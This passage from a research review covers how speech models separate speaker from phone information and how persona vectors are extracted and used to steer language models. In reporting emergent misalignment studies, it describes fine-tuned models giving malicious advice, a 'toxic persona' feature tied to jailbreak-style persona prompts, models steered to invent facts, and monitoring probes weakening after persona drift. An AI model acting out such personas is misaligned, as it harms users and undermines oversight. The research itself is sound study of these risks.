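In the larger CPC network, which has 512-dimensional activations, the top 20 speaker directions had an average cosine of 0.13 with their closest phone directions. The closest of 39 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.11, so the speaker and phone directions were almost as unrelated as random ones. Gender was a partial exception. When Liu and colleagues averaged the activations for every combination of speaker and phone, two of the three main directions distinguished men from women and also carried some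 information about the phone.

They then erased the speaker directions and trained linear probes on what was left. Accuracy at identifying the speaker from a single activation fell from 99.6% to 17.7% (chance is 2.5%), while accuracy on phones hardly changed (74.8% before, 74.6% after). The erasure worked less well on new speakers. When the directions came from 251 other people, a probe still identified the speaker 34.5% of the time. Subtracting each recording's average activation instead gave a slightly lower figure, 31.0%, but helped less with telling phones apart.

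CPC's training did favour phones in one respect, because the false continuations came from the same speaker as the true one. Much as in ContentVec, recognising the speaker therefore didn't help to reject them. But APC's speaker and phone directions showed a similar pattern, even though its training has no such feature.

Cosines between pairs of directions are hard to summarize, because an overlap matters more if both directions carry a lot of the variation. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined them into one score in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. They erased the speaker directions from the phone averages one at a time, starting with the most important, and plotted the share of variation between phones that remained against the share of variation between speakers that the erased directions accounted for. If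 the first speaker direction accounts for 60% of the variation between speakers and erasing it also removes 30% of the variation between phones, the curve is at 70% when it reaches the 60% mark. The score is the area under the curve, which equals 1 if no variation between phones is lost.

All six trained models, including HuBERT and WavLM, scored high on orthogonality between speaker and phone directions. In a CPC network with random weights, the main speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned, so training must have separated them. But an untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, though lower than the trained models, so some of the orthogonality comes from the architecture.

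Layers with higher orthogonality scores also tended to be better for recognising phones, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformer models. Phone recognition correlated more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.90 across the six trained models, with isotropy, which here means how evenly the phone averages spread over the available directions. Orthogonality may therefore matter less for recognising phones than having them well spread out. Both properties could also be side effects of whatever makes some layers more phonetic than others.

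### Is independence the reason?

Liu and colleagues expected speaker and phone information to be orthogonal because speakers and phones vary independently, a condition that also helped systems trained to separate them. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on languages with lexical tones, which are pitch patterns that distinguish words. They used four models of the same design, trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese.

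Phones and speakers were largely orthogonal in all four. Tones and speakers were somewhat less so, which fits with pitch depending on the speaker. Tones and phones were most separate when the test recordings were in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai. Gubian and colleagues also used counts of how often each tone occurred with each phone to calculate their mutual information, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely dependent). For syllable-final consonants, it was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. This is the order the explanation predicts, but three languages would fall into it by chance one time in six.

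Speech models also separate factors that are related, so independence can't be the whole explanation. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that one activation carries information about the previous, current and next phone in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Neighbouring phones are not independent, since every language allows some sequences and forbids others. Choi and colleagues reason that if the features of different phones were added together in the same subspace, the network couldn't distinguish a voiced current phone from a voiced previous one. A network may therefore keep two related factors apart because it needs to distinguish them.

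### Converting a voice with one matrix

Orthogonal averages don't guarantee that one can change the speaker and leave the words alone. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *LinearVC*, tried to do this with a single matrix:

1. WavLM turns recordings of the source and target speakers into activations of 1,024 numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds.
2. For each source activation, a program finds the most similar target activation, which usually belongs to the same sound.
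3. With the source activations as the rows of X and their partners as the rows of Y, linear regression finds the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖².
4. To convert a new recording, the system multiplies each of its activations by W, and a separate network called a vocoder turns the result into sound.

The regression needs less than three minutes of speech from each person. On test recordings, the converted speech had a word error rate of 4.9%, against 4.3% for the originals. Listeners found it about as natural and as close to the target speaker's voice as the output of SoundStorm, a large speech generator that Kamper and colleagues had trained on 60,000 hours of audio.

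They then constrained the matrix. In these experiments, the verifier has to distinguish conversions from real recordings of the target, so a higher equal error rate means a better imitation, and 50% means a perfect one.

| Change to the activations | Word error rate | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | 4.1% | – |
| Add a constant vector | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Rotate or reflect | 5.1% | 27.7% |
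| Rotate or reflect, and add a constant | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Any linear map | 5.4% | 31.8% |
| Any linear map, and add a constant | 5.5% | 31.8% |

The best-fitting constant vector is the average target activation minus the average source activation, over the matched pairs. Ordinary persona steering also adds a constant vector, usually a difference of averages. In LinearVC, adding this vector preserved the words and audibly changed the voice, but the result didn't sound much like the target speaker.

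An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in two dimensions speaker A's "ee" is at (10, 0) and A's "ah" is at (0, 10), and that speaker B's sounds are the same pattern rotated by 30 degrees, with "ee" at (8.7, 5) and "ah" at (−5, 8.7). Each of A's sounds is 5.2 units from B's version. Adding the best constant, (−3.2, 1.8), to A's sounds still leaves each one 3.7 units away, whereas rotating them by 30 degrees matches B's exactly.

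If every activation were the sum of a part for the sound and a part for the speaker, adding one constant would be enough to replace the speaker. One constant is not enough, which suggests that a speaker's effect on the activations depends on the sound. The averages that Liu and colleagues compared could be orthogonal even if speaker and sound interact considerably, because averaging a speaker's activations over all sounds hides any effect that differs from one sound to the next.

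Kamper and colleagues see the success of rotation as evidence that content and speaker lie in different subspaces. But rotating the whole space can also move the content directions, so the result more directly suggests that the activations for two speakers' sounds form nearly the same shape at different angles. Rotation preserves the distances between activations, which may be why it leaves the words intact.

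Subtracting a constant to remove speaker information had a similar limit. *Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) used a description of the voice to predict one vector for each recording, then subtracted it from every activation in that recording. The accuracy of a classifier choosing among ten speakers fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, still far above the roughly 10% expected by chance. The speakers no longer formed clusters in a two-dimensional plot, and Ruggiero and colleagues call the result speaker-independent, but the classifier's accuracy contradicts that description. The remaining speaker information may lie in effects that differ between sounds, or the predicted vectors may have been inaccurate.

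Adding a constant vector works better when the aim is to make one feature stronger or weaker. In *[b] = [d]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation of unvoiced consonants from that of voiced ones. Adding the difference to the activations of a "p" made it sound like a "b", and adding a larger multiple made it more strongly voiced. They did the same for other features of consonants and vowels, and in all eight cases the expected acoustic property, such as the frequency of a formant, rose or fell steadily as they increased the multiple. This is closer to most persona steering, where the goal is to make a model more sarcastic, for example, not to have it imitate a particular person.

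### Do local maps do better?

If a speaker's effect depends on the sound, several matrices might work better than one. Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-GMMVC*, extended LinearVC in this way. Their system sorts activations into K overlapping groups, fits a linear map for each, and blends the results:

ŷ = Σₖ p(k|x) (Wₖx + bₖ)

where x is the source activation, ŷ the converted one, and p(k|x) the probability that x belongs to group k. With K = 1, this is LinearVC with an added constant.

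The test used six speakers, with 300 training recordings of two or three seconds each. Adding only a constant gave an equal error rate of 0.6%, compared with 25.7% for one linear map, 26.4% for two and 27.4% for four. The recordings and verifier differed from those in the LinearVC experiments, so the absolute figures aren't comparable, but the constant again did far worse than a full linear map.

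The gain from extra maps was small, and listeners didn't confirm it. On a four-point scale, they rated similarity to the target at 2.84 for one map and 2.85 for four. LinearVC itself is mathematically equivalent to the one-map version but got 2.64, so the ratings vary by more than the difference between one map and four.

With two groups, one tended to cover sounds such as vowels and nasals, and the other sounds such as stops and fricatives. The best way to change the speaker thus seems to differ somewhat between kinds of sound, although a single matrix captures most of the change. More groups might reveal more differences, but each one adds many values to estimate, and Tanabu and colleagues tried no more than four.

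### A content space that speakers share

Kamper and colleagues also tried to isolate the content itself. They matched the activations of many speakers sound by sound, put those of speaker k in a matrix Xₖ, and looked for the closest approximation of the form

Xₖ ≈ C Sₖ

Each row of C describes the content of one slice of speech in r numbers, which are the same for every speaker. The matrix Sₖ turns this description into speaker k's activation. To convert a voice, the system approximately undoes the source speaker's matrix and applies the target's. Because the speaker's matrix multiplies the content instead of being added to it, the same speaker can affect different sounds differently.

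The number r, called the rank, works much like the width of AutoVC's bottleneck. At a rank of 16, a speech recogniser got fewer than 4% of the characters wrong, against 2.1% on the original recordings, but the voice was a poor match for the target. Kamper and colleagues chose a rank of about 100 as a compromise. On the test recordings this gave a word error rate of 4.7% and an equal error rate of 35.2%, about as good as the unrestricted matrix. Above a rank of 200 the imitation got worse again. Based on the converted audio, they suspect that information about the source speaker was leaking into C, but they didn't train a probe on C to check.

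Undoing the source speaker's matrix works only for speakers in the training set, because the matrix must be known. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one linear map that estimates content from any speaker's activations. The map's error levelled off at around 50 training speakers and was lower than the error from undoing the speaker's own matrix, because the fitted map also accounts for noise.

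The content space is better defined than the axes within it. Van Niekerk and colleagues note that replacing C with CH and every Sₖ with H⁻¹Sₖ, for any invertible matrix H, leaves the product unchanged. One therefore can't tell from the data which column of C stands for which property, a limited form of the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues described. But when Van Niekerk and colleagues derived the space from two groups with no speakers in common, the angle between the two resulting spaces shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of speakers in each group.

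"Content" in this factorisation means whatever varies within a recording, so it includes prosody. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) changed one dimension at a time, listened to the result, and found that both the speaker and content parts affect pitch. Changing the main speaker dimension moved the average pitch between about 100 and 250 hertz, but large changes also altered the speaker's apparent gender. Changing a content dimension moved it between 100 and 300 hertz without altering apparent gender, because this dimension affected the manner of speaking from moment to moment. It gave strong control over pitch even though the correlation was fairly weak, accounting for only 37.5% of the variation. Changing it too much added noise and made a low voice suddenly higher.

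The link between pitch and gender also appears without this factorisation. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026), by the same researchers, averaged activations over each utterance in a range of models and found that the direction of greatest variation encoded pitch and gender together.

### One factor, several subspaces

The subspace each of these studies found may depend on the method used to find it. Naowarat and colleagues compared five methods, first on gender in BERT's representations of short biographies. The direction mentioned earlier, which left gender almost as readable outside it as inside, came from a logistic regression probe. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, found a direction that retained gender equally well, but gender could be predicted from outside it with only 58.6% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing.

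Thus at least two directions in BERT each hold gender information almost perfectly, but only one comes close to leaving none outside it. The measured angle between gender and another concept could depend on which direction the method found. Naowarat and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should draw conclusions about a concept's geometry only from a subspace with both high retention and low leakage.

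The result also depends on which concept is erased. Erasing LEACE's gender direction raised the error rate for predicting a person's profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Erasing its subspace for the 28 professions raised the error rate for predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about changing a trait. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the model's output, steering with v + v₀ gives the same result as steering with v, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which vector represents the trait. The proof treats the later layers as linear, which is reasonable only when the steering vector is small. It also requires a v₀ that has no effect on the output for any prompt, and whether a real model has one is an empirical question.

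Their experiments don't settle it. They steered two language models towards five traits, such as formality and agreeableness. Adding a random orthogonal vector hardly changed the scores from trait classifiers, but it did change the output. In the Qwen model, steering towards formality shifted the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and the extra vector shifted them by another 40.9. The classifier scores didn't reflect most of that change. In the Llama model, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 also produced similar sentiment scores. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions ought to have opposite effects, so it's more likely that neither changed the measured sentiment much. The BERT result is better evidence that a concept can have several directions, although it concerns reading a concept rather than steering with it.

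### Phones stay in their subspace, speakers don't

Naowarat and colleagues then studied phones and speakers in the eleventh layer of HuBERT. They found each subspace using recordings of 40 people and tested it on recordings of 40 others. The table compares three of their methods with the best possible values. "Averages" is the method Liu and colleagues used.

| Subspace and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
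|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phones**, best possible | 87.8% | 7.8% | 97.3% | 20.1% |
| LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 94.3% | 21.2% |
| Averages | 76.6% | 29.6% | 94.6% | 21.1% |
| Logistic regression | 87.0% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 22.6% |
| **Speakers**, best possible | 79.9% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 12.2% |
| LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |
| Averages | 18.1% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 63.0% | 73.8% | 12.4% |

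Almost all the information in the phone subspace is also present outside it when measured with logistic regression, but with LEACE, the subspace contains most of the information about phones and little about speakers. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that phone information is both contained in the subspace and disentangled from speaker information, though the leakage of 29.6% is still almost four times the chance level.

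The speaker subspace computed from averages also carries information about phones, despite being nearly orthogonal to them. A probe that reads only this subspace identifies 61.3% of phones correctly, slightly more than one that reads a random subspace of the same size. This is compatible with Mohamed and colleagues' finding that HuBERT's speaker and phone averages are largely orthogonal, because their score measures how much of the variation overlaps, and a probe can amplify a weak signal that contributes little to the variation. Erasing the subspace had almost no effect on phone recognition because HuBERT also represents phones elsewhere.

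None of the methods confined speaker identity to the subspace. At best, a probe could identify the speaker from inside the subspace for 48.9% of activations, and from outside it for 54.4%. The methods failed because they were tested on new speakers. When Naowarat and colleagues used the same 40 people to find and test the subspace, LEACE's scores were nearly perfect. A subspace that distinguishes 40 voices evidently misses much of what distinguishes other voices.

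Taking the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped, but only moderately as long as it had 40 dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues then let it grow, up to almost all of the 768 dimensions in HuBERT's activations:

| Dimensions in the speaker subspace | Speaker accuracy outside it | Phone error outside it | Phone error inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% | 83.9% |
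| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% | 30.2% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% | 13.9% |

Erasing 500 dimensions raises the phone error only from 12.2% to 17.1%, but speaker accuracy is still more than twice the 2.7% expected from guessing. When enough dimensions are erased to bring speaker accuracy close to that level, over a third of the phones are wrong. By then, the "speaker" subspace no longer describes the speaker alone, since a probe can read most of the phones from it. Naowarat and colleagues found no well-contained speaker subspace in any other layer either.

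They expect the same difficulty with any concept that has an open-ended set of values, such as faces or languages, because researchers can only estimate the subspace from a sample. The set of characters a language model can play is also open-ended.

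## How are persona directions found, and what do they capture?

Speech researchers can collect recordings of forty people and average the activations for each person. Language model researchers have no such collection for a model's characters, so they ask the model to play a character and compare its activations in and out of that role.

### From a trait description to a vector

Most recent work adapts the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which summarises research by Runjin Chen and colleagues on two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. The method starts from the name of a trait and a short description, such as "evil" and a sentence about seeking to harm or manipulate people. It then has five steps:

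1. A language model uses the description to write opposing instructions, some asking for the trait and some for its opposite. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to show, and a guide for scoring the answers.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. An evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
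3. Another model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard answers that score too low on either.
4. For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens. They then average over the answers in each set and subtract.
5. They repeat this at other layers and choose one of the resulting vectors.

The fourth step gives the persona vector:

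v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, D⁻ is the set that don't, and h(x) is the average activation over the tokens of answer x. The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻.

Researchers choose the layer in different ways. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steered at each candidate layer with the same strength and, among the layers where coherence stayed at 50 or above, kept the one where the trait was strongest. *Persona Matters* (2026) took a layer about halfway through the network. When researchers choose a layer because steering works there, successful steering is not independent evidence that they found the trait.

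The method also requires a model that will produce answers showing the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write evil answers, which left D⁺ empty. When they extracted the vector from a fine-tuned version and added it to the original model, the original expressed the trait, even though the standard method had found no direction for it.

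### Does the vector predict and cause the trait?

To test whether the vector could predict a trait, the Anthropic researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations lay along the vector before the model began its answer. The values were higher when the model went on to give an evil, flattering or made-up answer. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a prompt that encourages evil also mentions it, and the values may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

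A test on training data is harder to explain that way. The researchers selected real conversations that lay far along a persona vector, removed those in which a language model detected the trait, and fine-tuned a model on the rest. That model still showed the trait more strongly than one trained on random conversations. For example, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, although nobody had labelled them as flattery.

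Steering provides the evidence that the vectors cause the traits. Adding the "hallucination" vector, for example, made the models invent facts. Zeng and colleagues repeated this for 53 traits in two models, with a judge scoring each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it, and natural if it already scored 70 or more and gained no more than 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was resistant. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and six were resistant, including "evil".

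The results show little about the vectors for the natural traits, because the researchers only steered upwards and scores that were already near the top couldn't rise much. The traits closest to capabilities in the study were the nine traits of AI agents, including resourcefulness and awareness of context, and all nine were natural in both models.

Adding a trait vector can also strengthen a trait that doesn't depend on that direction alone. In the small Llama models tested in *The Steerable Self*, adding a trait vector raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer, but erasing the direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

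Different vectors can also steer the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at successive stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They obtained working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The earliest vectors were about 73 degrees from those at the end of pretraining (a cosine of about 0.3), but they still steered the finished chat model. Later vectors generally had larger effects. The early and late vectors may share a part that controls the trait and differ in parts that have little effect on it, so a vector that steers well may still contain much that is unrelated to the trait.

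### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector captures one trait that researchers named in advance. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead looked for the directions along which characters differ most. They studied three chat models from different families: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, with the help of another language model. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still calling itself an AI, or did not play it. The researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, so a role could have two vectors. After they dropped roles with too few usable answers,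 each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

They then subtracted the overall average and ran principal component analysis, the method Liu and colleagues used on the speaker averages. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end of the first component, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The model's default persona, the helpful Assistant, was almost at the evaluator's end. On the other leading components, it was somewhere in the middle.

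Lu and colleagues couldn't compare directions in different models directly, because the models' activations differ in number and meaning. Instead, they computed the cosine between every role vector and a given component in each model, then correlated these lists of cosines between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement was weaker for later components. For the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

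The first component of another model might not have this meaning, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

a = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of all the fully played roles)

At the middle layer of each model, this vector had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first component.

The result depends partly on the list of roles. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation in a sample, so a list without ghosts and leviathans might have produced a different first component. Lu and colleagues also gave all three models the same roles and questions, which would make the models' results more similar. But when they replaced the roles with 240 traits, the first component again ran from traits one expects of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) to traits one doesn't (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

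The axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues gave answers written by the chat version of Gemma to the base version, which has only been through pretraining, and found nearly identical components in the two. Since both versions read the same text, some of this similarity could come from the text. Their other test avoids this problem by adding the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma and Llama while they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose.

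It is less clear what the axis measures. Steering away from the Assistant clearly changes the identity a model presents. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, which is a change of genre as much as of character. The axis also does little to distinguish good characters from bad ones, since the angel and the demon lie about equally far from the Assistant.

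A model's position on the axis also depends heavily on what the user has just said. Lu and colleagues could predict 53–77% of the variation in where a response would fall from the user's latest message alone. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. They interpret this movement as the persona drifting, and their conversations with distressed users, in which the models became increasingly possessive, support that interpretation. But a checklist and a piece of ironic fiction differ as texts no matter who writes them, so some of the movement may reflect the kind of text rather than the persona.

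The persona components probably carry some content as well. Lu and colleagues found that these components accounted for 19.4–33.6% of the total variation in activations on ordinary assistant responses from a public collection of chats, even though the persona should vary little in such responses. They suggest that the remaining variation carries content and syntax.

### Features that nobody named in advance

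Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of traits or roles. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one to study why narrow training can change a model's whole character. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on code with security holes. Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice. A model they trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

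They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as it read pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. To find the features behind the change, they recorded activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

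Wang and colleagues worked out what the features stood for only afterwards, by looking at the texts that activated them most. The feature with the strongest effect was activated by quotations from morally questionable characters and by prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and they named it the "toxic persona". The increase in this feature's activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

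This is good evidence that the model already had a direction for a type of character and that fine-tuning used it, but weaker evidence that the direction represents only a character. Of the other nine features, several respond to sarcasm and others to kinds of writing (fan fiction, scathing reviews or first-person narrative). Their directions are also more similar to each other than those of random features.

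Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. A sarcastic character may say false things on purpose, so a wrong answer under steering doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Steering one trait moves others

The most detailed figures on whether trait directions affect only the intended trait come from Bhandari and colleagues, who steered the Big Five personality traits in Llama and Ministral. For eight of the ten trait vectors (five per model), the largest side effect was at least as big as the intended change. The effect of steering openness in Llama, described earlier, was typical. In Ministral, steering for agreeableness moved agreeableness by 2.7 points and neuroticism by 3.3.

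Making the directions orthogonal reduced side effects slightly, though by more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The average of the largest side effects fell from about 2.9 to 2.6 points, while the average intended change stayed at about 2.7. Afterwards, the largest side effect matched or exceeded the intended change for only two of the ten vectors.

The remaining side effects may occur because the vectors still mix in other traits, which better extraction could fix. But if the model itself associates openness with calmness and friendliness, even a perfect vector for openness would make the answers calmer and friendlier.

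If traits did combine simply, the direction for two traits together would be a weighted sum of their separate directions. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, tested this with eight styles of thinking from Jungian psychology. They collected more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each one on all eight. For each pair of styles, they extracted a direction from the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores, then tried to rebuild it as

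u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the directions for the single styles and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The matching styles rebuilt the twelve joint directions better than unrelated ones did, but left a substantial remainder. Some of it may be noise, because each direction came from only ten characters at either end, answering five questions each.

Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits badly weakened each other, but this never happened when one of the two was natural. They applied both vectors at maximum strength, so the combined steering was stronger than for one trait alone, which could explain part of the weakening.

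### The same trait in a different character

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model is in its default persona, then assume the vector applies to other personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested this assumption by extracting the vectors again after prompting the model to adopt another persona. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on which persona was active. The effects of steering and the accuracy of probes also differed more when the vectors differed more.

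If persona and trait added up in the activations, the subtraction would cancel the persona, and every persona would give the same vector. Differences between the vectors beyond noise therefore mean persona and trait interact, as speaker and sound did in LinearVC.

The interaction could arise partly from the text, since an assertive pirate and an assertive nurse use different words. Whatever the cause, a monitoring probe trained on the default Assistant may work less well once the model has drifted into another character, which is when a developer would most want to rely on it.

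### Where in the network do personas differ?

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three 32-layer models short statements that either fitted or didn't fit one of 14 personas, covering personality, ethics and politics, and compared the activations at the last token. Large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers, whereas the extraction method usually selects middle layers.

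They also identified which of the 4,096 numbers in an activation responded most to each persona in the last layer of Llama 3. The ethical positions overlapped most, sharing 17.6% of the numbers. The political views had the most numbers of their own, between 2.1% and 5.5%. But a direction can use all 4,096 numbers at once, so two personas could share many of them and still have orthogonal directions.

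In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain place the important steps in much earlier layers. They assigned personas to a model, gave it an objective task, and swapped activations between runs to find which parts of the model affected the answer. Early layers turned the words describing the persona into a richer representation, and attention in the middle layers used it to shape the output.

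The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Cintas and colleagues measured in which layers one can tell personas apart as the model reads someone's opinions, and Poonia and Jain measured in which layers an assigned persona influences an answer. The last layers mostly prepare the next word, so personas may be easy to distinguish there simply because they lead to different words. The middle layers look more promising for changing a persona.

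*Steering at the Source* (2026) offers some evidence that persona vectors change across layers differently from the activations for general text. In the paper's Llama model, the vectors changed direction sharply at layers where those activations did not shift comparably.

### What the contrasting prompts leave in

Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets of answers have in common and keeps every way they differ on average. As *SYNC* (2026) states, this method assumes that two answers to the same prompt differ only in how they express the persona. In practice, they differ in other ways too.

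Suppose in-character answers differ from the others by 4 units along the trait's true direction and by 3 units along an orthogonal direction for carelessness. The persona vector has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the trait direction. Steering 5 units along it adds 4 units of the trait and 3 units of carelessness. The model might then do worse on a mathematics test, and a researcher might conclude that the persona and mathematical ability are entangled, even though the lower score came from the choice of examples used to compute the vector.

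Answer quality is therefore the most troublesome confound for separating persona from capability. The coherence threshold removes gibberish, but it doesn't make the two sets of answers equally careful or correct. The "hallucination" trait is itself a difference in correctness. Quality and character may also be linked within the model. When the Anthropic researchers fine-tuned a model on mistaken answers to mathematics problems, it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up.

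Topic is a smaller problem, because both sets answer the same questions. But the judge may reject more answers to some questions than to others, which would leave the sets unbalanced. Answers to the same question can also differ in topic. For example, an evil answer about a lost wallet discusses theft, while a harmless one discusses finding the owner.

Averaging over tokens stops long answers from counting more than short ones, but length still has a subtler effect. Long answers include more tokens from late in the text, where the activations may differ from those near the start.

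Tone may be impossible to remove completely, because it is part of how a character is expressed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" changed in parallel during training, and they suspect that the two are intertwined. A shared hostile tone could explain the parallel changes.

Better matching removes some of these differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) kept the text identical. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote each answer under a neutral prompt, then read it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer's topic, tone, length and quality are the same in both readings,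 so the difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker.

Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains and found that the persona directions were largely similar. But the persona subspace also overlapped with the subspaces for style (0.182) and topic (0.097), on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. Chance would give about 0.0016.

This design does not remove the effect of the description's wording, because attention carries information from the prompt into the tokens of the answer. Nadaf varied the wording across twelve pairs of descriptions, which should reduce the effect of any single word. The model also read the answers rather than writing them in character. But adding the resulting subspace to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, so the directions affect the model's behavior as well as how it represents a speaker.

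## Does changing the persona change what the model can do?

Adding a persona vector changes how a model behaves. To find out whether it also changes what the model can do, researchers steer the model with the vector and test it, most often on MMLU. This benchmark has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers. Some researchers multiply the raw difference between two averages, whose length depends on the model and the trait, while others first scale that difference to a length of one. A strength of 2 in one experiment may therefore change the activations more than a strength of 4 in another.

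### Scores on multiple-choice exams

In work summarised by Anthropic, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Subtracting the matching persona vector when running the fine-tuned models reversed the change in character, but it could also lower their MMLU scores. The researchers then added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the models could fit the data with smaller changes to their weights. They acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU.

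A model steered only during training is tested with its activations unshifted, unlike a model steered during use, so its better score doesn't mean that steering during training interferes less with the model's knowledge. The score shows that the weights still hold the knowledge once the vector is gone, but it is weak evidence that persona and knowledge lie along separate directions.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models during fine-tuning by adding a sycophancy or hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The training data showed the same trait as the vector. MMLU scores ranged from 69.6% to 70.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 74.7% to 76.2% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 58.0% to 62.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. For any one model and trait, changing the strength moved the score by at most 2.1 points, so the choice of training data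 must have affected Llama's score more than the steering did.

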